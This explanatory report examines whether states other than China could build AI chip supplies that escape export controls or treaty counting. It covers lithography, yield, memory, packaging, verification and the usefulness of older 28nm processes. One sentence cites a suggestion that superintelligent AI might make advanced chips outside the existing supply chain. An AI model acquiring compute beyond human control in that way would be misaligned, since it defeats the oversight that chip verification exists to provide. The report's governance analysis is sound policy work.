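# Whether states other than China could build an independent supply of AI chips

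## How AI chips are made and who controls each step

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. No country makes such a chip alone. Typically an American company designs it, a Taiwanese factory manufactures it with Dutch, American and Japanese machines, and South Korean firms supply most of the memory that sits beside it. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan (the "allied jurisdictions") control most of the steps that are hard to copy, and they loosely coordinate their restrictions on exports of chips and chipmaking machines.

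China is building its own chip industry outside that group. Whether Russia, India, the Gulf states or any other state could do the same depends on how many steps a newcomer would have to master and how hard each one is.

### Design and masks

Engineers write code describing what a chip's circuits should do, and design software turns it into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them. They also license ready-made blocks, such as processor cores, so they don't have to design every part themselves. Chips designed by four American companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and China's Huawei make up the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

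The software behind them comes from even fewer places. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using market data from around 2021, put American firms' share of the design software market at 96%. American firms had 52% of the market for licensed core designs and British firms had 43%, the British share being that of Arm, which has a Japanese owner. Lin doubted that design would be easy to monopolise for long, since software and designs are easier to transfer and use than machines. That seems right, and Huawei's presence among the five is some evidence for it. But a finished design is hard to move between factories, because engineers draw it to the rules of one foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs) and one process. Changing foundry means redoing much of the layout.

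The layout then goes onto photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip at several times its final size. Japan supplied 53% of advanced photomasks in Lin's data, the United States 40% and Taiwan 7%. Electron-beam machines draw the masks, and two Japanese firms, JEOL and NuFlare, made 91% of these machines. An electron beam can also draw the pattern on a wafer without a mask, but too slowly for mass production.

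### The cycle inside the fab

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin silicon discs, now usually 300mm across. The fab repeats the same cycle of steps for each layer of the chip. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film, and another machine, the track, spreads a light-sensitive resist on top. The lithography machine then shines light through the mask to print the pattern. ASML's *Lithography principles* describes the machine as essentially a projection system. It shrinks the image, prints one copy, shifts the wafer and prints the next. The track then develops the resist, and an etching tool carves the pattern into the film below. Cleaning tools strip the remaining resist, and a polishing tool flattens the surface for the next layer. Inspection tools check the wafer along the way for defects and misplaced patterns.

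A different small group of companies makes each type of machine. The 2024 figures below come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and are based on the companies' own reported sales.

| Tool | Leading countries, by share of sales | Leading firms | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | ASML, Nikon | CSET, 2024 |
| Resist tracks (for DUV and EUV) | Japan 96% | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Lin, about 2021 |
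| Deposition | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11% | Applied Materials, Lam Research | CSET, 2024 |
| Dry etching | United States 59%, Japan 29% | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | CSET, 2024 |
| Polishing | United States 60% | Applied Materials | CSET, 2024 |

The leading maker of inspection tools is KLA, an American firm. TechInsights' *Solid CSUB Rebound* (2025) lists it among the five toolmakers that drive the equipment market, along with ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron.

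Shares like these understate how much a fab depends on its suppliers. A line that has every tool except the track cannot print a layer, however small the track's share of the total cost.

### Node names

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology, or process node, in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means denser and more efficient chips. The number once tracked a real dimension of the transistor, but it no longer measures any one feature. For example, ASML's standard EUV machines resolve features of 13nm, according to the company's product text on eTesters, but chipmakers use them for the 7nm, 5nm and 3nm nodes.

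"Mature" here means 28nm and above. The leading edge is the newest generation in volume production, which was 2nm in late 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest foundry, earned 8% of its wafer revenue from 2nm in the third quarter, 33% from 3nm, 28% from 5nm and 10% from 7nm (박, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*). AI accelerators tend to be made a step behind the newest node. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use versions of TSMC's 4nm process, Amazon's Trainium2 uses 5nm, and AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation TPU use 3nm.

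### Why the wavelength of light matters

Lithography sets the limit on how fine a pattern can be, and one formula, the Rayleigh criterion, describes that limit:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The wavelength is that of the light, and the numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The last term, k1, covers everything else about the process. Engineers lower it with better resists, masks and illumination, but ASML puts its minimum at 0.25.

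The industry has moved to shorter wavelengths of light over time. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths of 248nm or 193nm. The most capable are immersion scanners, which hold a film of water under the lens. The water raises the numerical aperture, which cannot exceed 1 in air, to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5nm. Setting k1 at 0.30 for all these machines gives resolutions close to what they achieve in practice.

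| Light | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature at k1 = 0.30 | Published resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 248nm DUV | 0.93 | 0.30 × 248 / 0.93 = 80nm | 80nm |
| 193nm immersion DUV | 1.35 | 0.30 × 193 / 1.35 = 43nm | 38–40nm |
| 13.5nm EUV | 0.33 | 0.30 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 12nm | 13nm |

The published figure for 248nm comes from the trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor, and the one for immersion comes from ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i*. That machine's 38nm resolution implies a k1 of about 0.27. Reducing k1 further would gain almost nothing, because even at its floor of 0.25 the resolution would be 36nm.

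Chipmakers who want finer patterns from DUV therefore print the same layer more than once. They split a dense pattern between two or more masks, print the first set of lines, then print the second set in the gaps. The Chinese foundry SMIC used this technique, called multiple patterning, to make 7nm chips for Huawei's phones with DUV machines. But each extra exposure takes scanner time and needs its own rounds of deposition and etching. It must also line up almost exactly with the one before. Errors of a few nanometres in this alignment, which the industry calls overlay, can ruin a chip.

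EUV avoids most of this trouble by printing in one exposure patterns that take immersion several. Its wavelength is 14 times shorter, but its numerical aperture is only a quarter as large, so the features it prints are about 3.5 times finer. A newer type of EUV machine, with a numerical aperture of 0.55, can print features as small as 8nm. Because air and glass absorb 13.5nm light, EUV machines keep the whole light path in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

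Only ASML builds EUV scanners. It also made about 91% of immersion DUV scanners in Lin's data, and Nikon of Japan made the rest. ASML depends on the German firm ZEISS, which has supplied the optics for all its systems since the late 1980s, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. ASML also has no spare capacity for new customers. It had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by as much again in 2028, but its customers kept raising their forecasts of how many machines they would need, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

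### Yield and know-how

Owning the machines is some way from making chips that work. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that function, and it largely decides whether a fab is worth running. The simplest textbook model treats defects as specks that fall at random:

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit area)

Under this formula, AI accelerators have low yields because they are so large. If a fab has 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of chips measuring one square centimetre will work, but only 45% of chips measuring eight, roughly the size of Nvidia's H100. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, as a less experienced fab might have, those yields fall to 61% and 2%. Real yields are higher because designers include spare cores and switch off faulty ones, but large chips still lose more to defects than small ones. A fab that makes small chips with decent yields may therefore be far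 from able to make accelerators.

Reducing defects is slow. A modern process has hundreds of steps, each with its own temperatures, timings and gas flows, and a small error in one may show up only much later. Engineers find the right settings by running wafers, tracing failures to their causes and trying again. Most of what they learn stays with the fab's staff and records, and with the toolmakers' engineers who service the machines.

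Samsung can buy the same EUV scanners as TSMC and has been making chips for decades, but in 2025 Brady Wang, an analyst at the market research firm Counterpoint, described it as struggling with yield at 3nm, in comments published by Design & Reuse. A year later, Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* still named better yield, now at 2nm, as Samsung's major target. A country starting from nothing would face the same problem without Samsung's experience.

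TSMC took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC 5.4% in the same data, as 蘇 (2026) reported in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*. Those figures include mature nodes. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of advanced nodes alone at roughly 90%. Intel and Samsung can also make advanced chips, and both had 2nm-class chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But they lack TSMC's volume. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, put TSMC's capacity target for 3nm alone at 165,000 wafers per month.

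### Memory and packaging

The fab produces a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. On its own, the die would be idle much of the time because data would arrive too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up the supply of data by stacking memory dies and placing the stacks beside the logic die. HBM has become the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that it made up about two-thirds of component spending by the four big American designers by the end of 2025. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the earlier H200.

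Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint figures reported in 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. Samsung may since have passed SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein estimated from export statistics that Samsung's third-quarter HBM sales were $8.7 billion and SK hynix's were $7.6 billion, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. The same article reports that SK hynix, then the clear leader, had trouble with data signals in its newest generation, HBM4, and won customers' approval late. So know-how is a problem in this industry too, and it requires different specialists.

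Advanced packaging joins the logic die and the memory stacks, which need more connections between them than ordinary packaging can fit. TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. The finished package then goes onto a circuit board with its power supply, and data centres buy that module. Epoch AI estimates that a fab makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the chip ships and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before.

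TSMC does this packaging itself for today's leading accelerators. Its CoWoS capacity grew from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later, and Zeng reported a target of 125,000. Even so, packaging and memory have limited the supply of accelerators more than logic has. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. National chip plans usually centre on a logic fab, but without HBM and packaging, the fab's dies could not be made into modern accelerators.

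### China's position

China has firms at most of these steps but trails at the hardest ones. SMIC is the third-largest foundry, and the memory maker CXMT earned 9% of global revenue from DRAM, the memory used to build HBM, in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Lithography is the main constraint. CSET found that in 2024 China's leading maker of lithography machines had only 4% of the market even for i-line tools, an old type used for legacy chips.

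### What concentration offers to verification

If several governments agreed to limit the computing power used for AI, each would want to know how many accelerators the others had. They could search the world for data centres or count chips where they are made. Counting chips looks feasible only because production is concentrated in so few companies. Nearly every leading accelerator contains a die from one company's fabs and memory from one of three suppliers, and goes through a packaging process that few companies can perform.

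Outsiders can already make rough estimates of AI chip production. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue at each node by estimated wafer prices to get the supply of wafers. It then uses sales figures and each chip's known specifications to estimate how many wafers, how much memory and how much packaging the chip designers used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* also estimates which companies hold the chips. Many of the inputs, including yields and prices, are guesses. Inspectors with access to the factories' records could make much better estimates. They could also check logic, memory and packaging against one another, because a hidden batch of accelerators would leave some of all three unaccounted for.

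All of this assumes that the list of producers is complete. If another state had its own fab, memory and packaging, and didn't share its records, even a perfect count in Taiwan and South Korea would give only a lower bound on the world's accelerators. The shortfall would depend on how many working chips that state could make.

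## What would count as an independent or unmonitored supply

A state's own supply of AI chips is independent if other governments cannot stop production by withholding machines, and unmonitored if they cannot count the chips. Either could worry those governments, and a state could have one without the other. Several things that look like chip independence meet neither definition.

### Independent supply

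A supply of AI chips is independent if production of finished accelerators would continue through a tool cut-off, in which foreign suppliers stop selling and servicing a fab's machines and providing spare parts. A state that made its own logic dies but bought all its high-bandwidth memory from South Korea would not qualify, because the governments that cut off the tools could stop the memory too. It might still qualify with weaker memory. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which entered mass production in early 2026, probably uses memory closer to the kind used in phones, with half the bandwidth of the older 910C, according to Epoch AI.

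A supply that depends on foreign machines still counts as independent here if the machines are Chinese, because it would be out of reach of allied export controls. A fab full of Chinese machines could keep running if the allied jurisdictions cut it off, but could stop if China did. China would therefore have the same power over it that the allied jurisdictions have over most fabs today.

The hardest word to define is "continue". A fab that bought its tools before a ban may run for years afterwards on stored parts and spares stripped from other machines. How long it lasts should be compared with the life of its chips. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary by If Anyone Builds It on a draft treaty, puts that life at only a few years. If the fab fails before its chips do, the state in effect has a one-off stock. A rough bar, then, is that the fab keeps up most of its output for five years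 after the cut-off. Five years is a judgement, and a fab that lasted three would still matter while it ran.

### Things that look like independence

TSMC's Arizona site makes 4nm chips, but it isn't independent in the sense used here, because a 4nm line depends on Dutch scanners and Japanese resist tracks. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona* uses the word more loosely when it describes the planned site as an "independent leading-edge semiconductor manufacturing cluster". The site has also depended on packaging abroad. Domino Theory's *Advanced Packaging Is the Latest AI Bottleneck* reports that the first Blackwell chips TSMC made there for Nvidia had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) reports that crucial packaging steps were still offshore in July 2026. TSMC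 plans to have its own advanced packaging plant in Arizona by 2029, according to TrendForce.

A state has jurisdiction over a fab on its soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of data centres outside the United States, distinguishes a state's authority over its territory from its authority over its own companies abroad. By the same reasoning, the United States could send inspectors into TSMC's Arizona fab, and Taiwan could put pressure on the company. The toolmakers' governments also have leverage over the fab, wherever it is.

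Owning a chipmaker gives a state even less control over supply. Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, held 77.05% of the American foundry GlobalFoundries in March 2026, according to Mubadala's *Schedule 13G*. It sold another $1.8 billion of shares in May, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Mubadala Technology Investment Company in Sale of GlobalFoundries Shares for $1.8 Billion* (2026) records. GlobalFoundries' fabs are in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Abu Dhabi gets profits and influence from them, but it could not keep them running against the wishes of those countries.

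A state that designs its own chips but has them made abroad is about as dependent as one that imports them. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled these parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. A packaging plant has the same weakness, because it needs dies and memory from other factories.

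Stocks of imported chips are the easiest to mistake for a supply because they can be so large. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese firms could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips). Chinese companies had designed about 904,000 of these. About as many were imported, half of them smuggled, and the rest were in data centres abroad. Such a stock wears out and shrinks relative to everyone else's. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At that pace, a stock that makes up a tenth of the world's total falls to a thirtieth within a year if its owner can't add to it.

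### Unmonitored supply

A supply of AI chips is unmonitored if the parties to an agreement cannot establish how many chips it produces and where they go. These agreements are still proposals, so the test is whether the parties could establish this if an agreement required it.

Where chips go matters as much as how many are made. A count of the dies leaving TSMC's factories would have included those in Huawei's 910C, but it wouldn't have shown that they would end up with Huawei.

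A supply can be unmonitored without being secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) covers chips diverted from declared fabs, chips made on undeclared machines inside declared fabs, and chips made at undeclared fabs. A well-known fab in a state that refuses inspectors also belongs on the list, because other governments would know where it was but not how many working accelerators it produced.

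Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a state's declaration is both correct and complete, and completeness is harder to verify. In 2024 the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had accepted its fuller inspection protocol. For another 61 it could vouch only for declared material, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That isn't evidence that the 61 were hiding anything. Likewise, calling a chip supply "unmonitored" describes what inspectors know about it, and a state could have such a supply without meaning to cheat.

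How close the count must be depends on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight sets of proposals, four of which name limits on computing power. The caps on a single training run go from 10^24 to 10^27 arithmetic operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that, then:

number of H100s = cap on operations / (4 × 10^14 × length of the run in seconds)

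| Cap on a training run | H100s needed for one month | H100s needed for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | about 1,000 | about 80 |
| 10^25 operations | about 10,000 | about 800 |
| 10^27 operations | about 1 million | about 80,000 |

A count is good enough if its margin of error is smaller than the number of chips needed to break the rule. Outside estimates are much too imprecise to meet that standard. ChinaTalk's 90% range for Chinese-designed chips is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and the difference could be enough chips for six year-long runs at even the loosest cap. Under the strictest cap, almost any supply without inspectors would count as unmonitored.

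### Having one without the other

A state that fills a fab with ASML machines and then bars inspectors has a supply that is unmonitored but not independent, because it still needs foreign parts and servicing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes halting AI chip production in member states wherever tracking isn't possible, and refusing by default to sell chipmaking machines to non-members. Under such a treaty, a state that stayed out to avoid inspection would lose the ability to buy those machines. Its supply would be temporary, provided the other governments noticed and acted together.

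The reverse case is a state that builds its own chipmaking machines and lets inspectors in, much as Japan enriches uranium under IAEA inspection. Export controls couldn't stop the production, but the parties could count the chips. If the state later withdrew, the others would lose their count and couldn't threaten to cut off its supply. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that a state could join a treaty, build up a chip supply chain and then leave, so its draft treaty treats sales of chipmaking machines more cautiously than sales of chips, even between members.

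### The claim as four premises

The claim under test is that some state other than China could have a supply that is both independent and unmonitored. It needs four premises:

1. **Quality:** the state can make chips good enough to matter for AI.
2. **Quantity:** it can make enough of them.
3. **Tools:** production would survive a tool cut-off or draw on tools from elsewhere.
4. **Counting:** the output would escape counting.

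To escape export controls alone, a state needs quality, quantity and tools. To escape monitoring alone, it needs quality, quantity and counting.

The best evidence of quality is a working accelerator with measured speed, memory bandwidth and power use, plus a teardown showing who made the dies. A node name in a government plan is weak evidence. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so they can understate how useful a chip is for inference, the running of finished models. The H20, which Nvidia cut down to comply with American export rules, had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference. Nobody needs to stop or count chips that are useless for both training and inference.

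Someone worried about competition would judge the size of a state's supply against Nvidia's output, which Epoch AI puts at 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or against Huawei's 880,000. Someone worried about a treaty would ask whether the supply is enough for a run that reaches the caps. About 100,000 H100-equivalents would be enough to reach the loosest cap in a year.

Making 100,000 chips a year takes relatively few wafers. A 300mm wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of an H100's. At the 45% yield that the simple defect formula gives for a well-run fab, 100,000 working dies a year would take about 300 wafers a month, compared with TSMC's target of 165,000 wafers a month for 3nm alone. At the 2% yield of a less experienced fab, they would take about 7,000 a month. Smaller dies would reduce the number of wafers needed, which is probably why Huawei went from dies of about 665 square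 millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. These estimates assume a process like the H100's, and an older process would need more wafers. A fab's advertised capacity is therefore poor evidence of supply unless its process and yield are known, and the state would also need memory and packaging. A state that can't produce chips in quantity has a research programme, which would be a concern only under the strictest treaty.

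For tools, the evidence is who made each machine, who services it, how many spare parts are in stock, and how well fabs that have already lost foreign support are running. If this premise fails, export controls still work and other governments could shut down an unmonitored supply once they found it, though they couldn't recall the chips it had already made.

Whether a supply counts as unmonitored depends on whether the state would join an agreement and admit inspectors, whether suppliers' sales records would reveal its fab, and whether it could hide one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that many verification methods work only if secret chip production is infeasible. They put the number of fabs needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. Koopmanschap and Barten think covert fabs cannot make frontier chips today, but could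 become feasible if dangerous AI comes to need much less computing power. If a supply is monitored, other governments at least know how many chips they are dealing with.

Meeting one premise can also make another harder to meet. Allied machines improve the quality and quantity of chips, but they expose the fab to a supply cut-off and leave sales records. Home-built machines avoid both problems but reduce quality and quantity. A small fab is easier to hide but makes fewer chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds that the money and skilled people a country puts into known chip production are not available for secret production. Showing that a state could satisfy each premise with a different fab is therefore not enough, because the same production chain has to satisfy all four.

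### By 2030 and by the late 2030s

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and that the first fab was ramping up production in July 2026, after five years of construction. In late 2025, TSMC planned to start installing machines in the second fab in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce (2025), citing Nikkei. By July 2026, Chen gave the fourth quarter as the start date. After installation, qualifying the lines and raising output can take up to a year, or longer for advanced chips, which take more than 1,000 steps to make.

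TSMC is the most experienced foundry in the world and had access to the suppliers it needed, so a newcomer is unlikely to be faster. Any independent supply by 2030 would therefore come mostly from fabs that are already under construction or soon will be, using existing types of machine.

By the late 2030s, a state would have had time to build a fab, fail and try again, and new toolmakers would have had time to emerge. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, but China could be selling them some years later.

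The amount of computing power that matters will change too. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given AI capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a task that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. If the trend continued for even part of the 2030s, a chip output too small to matter in 2030 could later be ample for the same capability, though not for keeping up with the leaders. They also suggest that superintelligent AI could find ways to make advanced chips without the existing supply chain. It is hard to predict when that might happen, so a conclusion that states other than China could not build an independent supply is much less secure for the late 2030s than for 2030.

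## How old a process can be and still make useful AI chips

A fab can partly make up for slow chips by making more of them, so any test of an old process has to consider both the speed of the chips and how many a fab can make. Google and Nvidia had 28nm AI chips on the market or in their data centres in 2015. The published specifications of those chips are enough to estimate how useful a fab's entire output of them would be today.

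### From wafers to computing power

A round wafer holds fewer square dies than its area suggests, because the edge cuts some of them off. A common approximation is:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the dies lost at the edge. The simple defect formula then gives the yield. So:

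computing power per year = wafers per year × dies per wafer × yield × operations per second per die

If a 28nm fab processing 50,000 wafers a month, the size Tata plans in India, made only AI chips, its output would be an upper limit for a fab of that size. A real fab would also have other customers.

Google began using its first TPU, designed only for inference, in its data centres in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a chip with 65,536 small multipliers for 8-bit whole numbers. Each does a multiplication and an addition 700 million times a second, for a total of 92 trillion operations a second. Google did not publish the die's area but said it was no more than half that of a 662-square-millimetre Intel processor, or at most 331 square millimetres.

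TSMC made Nvidia's Tesla M40, a Maxwell-generation graphics processor, at 28nm. Nvidia aimed it at machine learning, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla M40 & M4 Server Cards*. It works in 32-bit floating point, a number format precise enough for training. According to NVIDIA's data sheet, a server with four M40s could train AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, in 9.6 hours, compared with five days for a server with two ordinary processors. TechPowerUp gives the die's area as 601 square millimetres.

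The H100's speed also depends on the number format. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* puts the chip's "total processing performance" at about 15,800. This measure is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, so the H100 can do about 1,975 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 988 trillion at 16 bits, the usual format for training.

| | First TPU | Tesla M40 | H100 |
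|---|---|---|---|
| Die area | up to 331 mm² | 601 mm² | about 814 mm² |
| Operations per second | 92 trillion (8-bit) | 7 trillion (32-bit) | 1,975 trillion (8-bit), 988 trillion (16-bit) |
| Memory | 8 GB | 12 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 34 GB/s | 288 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 75 W | 250 W | 700 W |

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, as in a well-run fab, the sums come out as follows.

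| | First TPU | Tesla M40 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 177 | 90 |
| Yield | 72% | 55% |
| Working dies per year | 76 million | 30 million |
| Dies needed to match one H100 | 21 (at 8 bits) | 141 (against 16 bits) |
| H100-equivalents per year | 3.6 million (8-bit) | 210,000 (16-bit) |

The same wafers therefore yield 17 times as many H100-equivalents with Google's TPU design. The TPU does 13 times as many operations per die, and its smaller size gives 2.6 times as many working dies. Multiplying these gives a factor of 34, but the H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, which halves the advantage.

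Most of the gap comes from the choice of arithmetic. Jouppi and colleagues cite an estimate that multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication. Multiplying 32-bit numbers takes even more of both. The TPU also leaves out most of the control circuitry that lets a graphics processor run many kinds of program, and control takes up just 2% of the TPU's die.

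Comparing the M40's 32-bit operations with the H100's 16-bit ones is useful because developers rarely train large models in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The comparison may look unfair to the M40, since the H100 manages only about 67 trillion operations a second in that arithmetic. By that measure, the 30 million M40s would count as 3 million H100s, more than the 16-bit comparison gives.

A 28nm chip designed today for training would outperform the M40. The TPU can multiply 16-bit whole numbers at a quarter of its full speed, and at that rate the fab's output would be worth 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Floating-point circuits take up more space than whole-number circuits, so if the fab made purpose-built training chips, its output would probably be worth between 210,000 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

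These estimates assume good yields. With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, TPU output falls to about 950,000 H100-equivalents and M40 output to about 19,000.

### Electricity

OpenAI's fleet of AI chips is a modern benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that the company had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used 1.9 gigawatts (GW), or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

The old TPUs needed to match one H100 draw 1.6 kilowatts by themselves. With Google's servers, which held four TPUs each, the total is 4.6 kilowatts at the servers' rated maximum, or about 2.1 at the power Google measured under load. An inference fleet of old TPUs would use two to four times as much electricity as OpenAI's. A rich state, or one with cheap gas, could accept that.

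Matching one H100 with M40s takes 35 kilowatts, before servers and cooling. A year's output of M40s from the fab would draw 7.4 GW, nearly four times as much as OpenAI's whole fleet, for about an eighth of the computing power. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one H100-equivalent would cost about $15,000 a year. The H100 cost $34,000 at release, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so the electricity would cost more than an H100 in a little over two years. CSET similarly found in 2020 that older AI chips can cost tens to thousands of times more for the same work.

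That comparison matters less to a state that cannot buy H100s. Such a state is limited by how much generating capacity it can spare.

### Memory bandwidth

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the whole prompt at once, and the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can do this. Then it generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, so memory bandwidth usually limits how fast it can generate the answer, as Schreiber explains in an article for the German AI company Aleph Alpha.

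The first TPU is badly suited to running language models. Jouppi and colleagues calculate that it must do about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps for each byte of weights it reads to keep its multipliers busy. A model with 8-bit weights does roughly one such step per byte for each conversation, so the TPU would have to serve about 1,350 conversations at the same time, and it lacks the memory to keep track of so many. Memory speed was a problem even with the networks of its day, which had between 5 million and 100 million weights. It limited four of the six workloads Google tested, and the chip's average speed was 21 trillion operations a second out of a possible 92 trillion.

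A model with 70 billion weights, middling by current standards, gives a feel for the difference. At 8 bits per weight it fills 70 gigabytes. Spread over just enough chips to hold it, the model could produce at most:

- about 4 tokens a second for each conversation on nine TPUs
- about 25 on six M40s
- about 48 on one H100.

The 141 M40s that match an H100's arithmetic speed have 12 times its combined memory bandwidth, whereas the 21 TPUs that match it have only about a fifth. So memory bandwidth is the main limit on a fleet of TPUs, and electricity is the main limit on a fleet of M40s.

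Google's engineers modelled a version of the TPU with GDDR5, the graphics memory that Nvidia's cards used, in place of ordinary DDR3. Memory bandwidth would have risen more than fivefold, and average speed on Google's mix of work would have risen 3.9-fold, or 3.2-fold counting the time the chip spends exchanging data with its server. The die would have grown by about 10%, and a four-chip server would have needed about 900 watts instead of 861. Twenty-one of these TPUs would have slightly more memory bandwidth than one H100. A state making inference chips at 28nm today would presumably copy the improved version.

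### Chip count and networking

Large models have to be split across many chips, which must then exchange results. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) therefore treats network bandwidth and delay as limits on inference, along with arithmetic and memory.

Both 28nm designs send and receive data through a standard expansion slot, which carries about 32 gigabytes a second in total, counting both directions. The H100's direct links to other chips carry 900. But a slower chip also has less data to send. Relative to its computing speed, the M40 has about five times as much link capacity as the H100, so the individual links need not be a bottleneck.

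Old chips are hard to use because a training run needs so many of them. A run of 10^25 operations would take about 800 H100s or 110,000 M40s running for a year. If each M40 fails once in five years on average, one would fail every 23 minutes, and training software can save its progress often enough to cope with that. A run of 10^27 operations would need 11 million M40s, and one would fail every 14 seconds. The run would have to continue through constant failures, on a network several times larger than anyone has built for AI. A lack of electricity would probably stop the project first, since the cards would draw 2.8 GW.

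Inference suffers much less, because separate conversations can run on separate small groups of chips and a failure interrupts only one group.

### How much HBM and advanced packaging would add

Neither 28nm chip has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging. The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google's TPU Architecture* reports that Google considered HBM a little extreme for an inference chip, but "a different story for training". Since then, language models have made bandwidth important for inference too. A state without HBM can still make AI chips, but they will perform worse than chips made on the same process with HBM.

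The best case for old processes with HBM is *Defying Moore*, an article in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. It asks how much a chip gains from moving from 12nm to 3nm with the same die area and the same memory. The answer depends on how the chip spends its time:

speed-up = 1 / (m/1 + c/14.5 + w/2.6)

Here m is the share of time spent waiting for memory, c is the share spent on arithmetic, and w is the share lost to other delays. A better process does not shorten the wait for memory, while the time spent on arithmetic shrinks 14.5-fold and the other delays shrink about 2.6-fold. For language models the article takes m = 0.26, c = 0.64 and w = 0.10, which gives a speed-up of only 2.9 times. The article also models a 12nm chip specialised for AI that is 1.4 times as fast as an H100 at inference and 1.1 times as fast at training.

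The result is less encouraging for most newcomers than it sounds. The 12nm chip exists only in simulation, and the H100 in the comparison is the slower 350-watt version. The simulated chip measures 830 square millimetres, about the largest that a scanner can print, so a novice fab would have very low yields. Nor is 12nm a mature process by the definition used here. The 2.9 also depends heavily on the workload. If arithmetic took 90% of the time and memory the rest, the formula would give 6.2.

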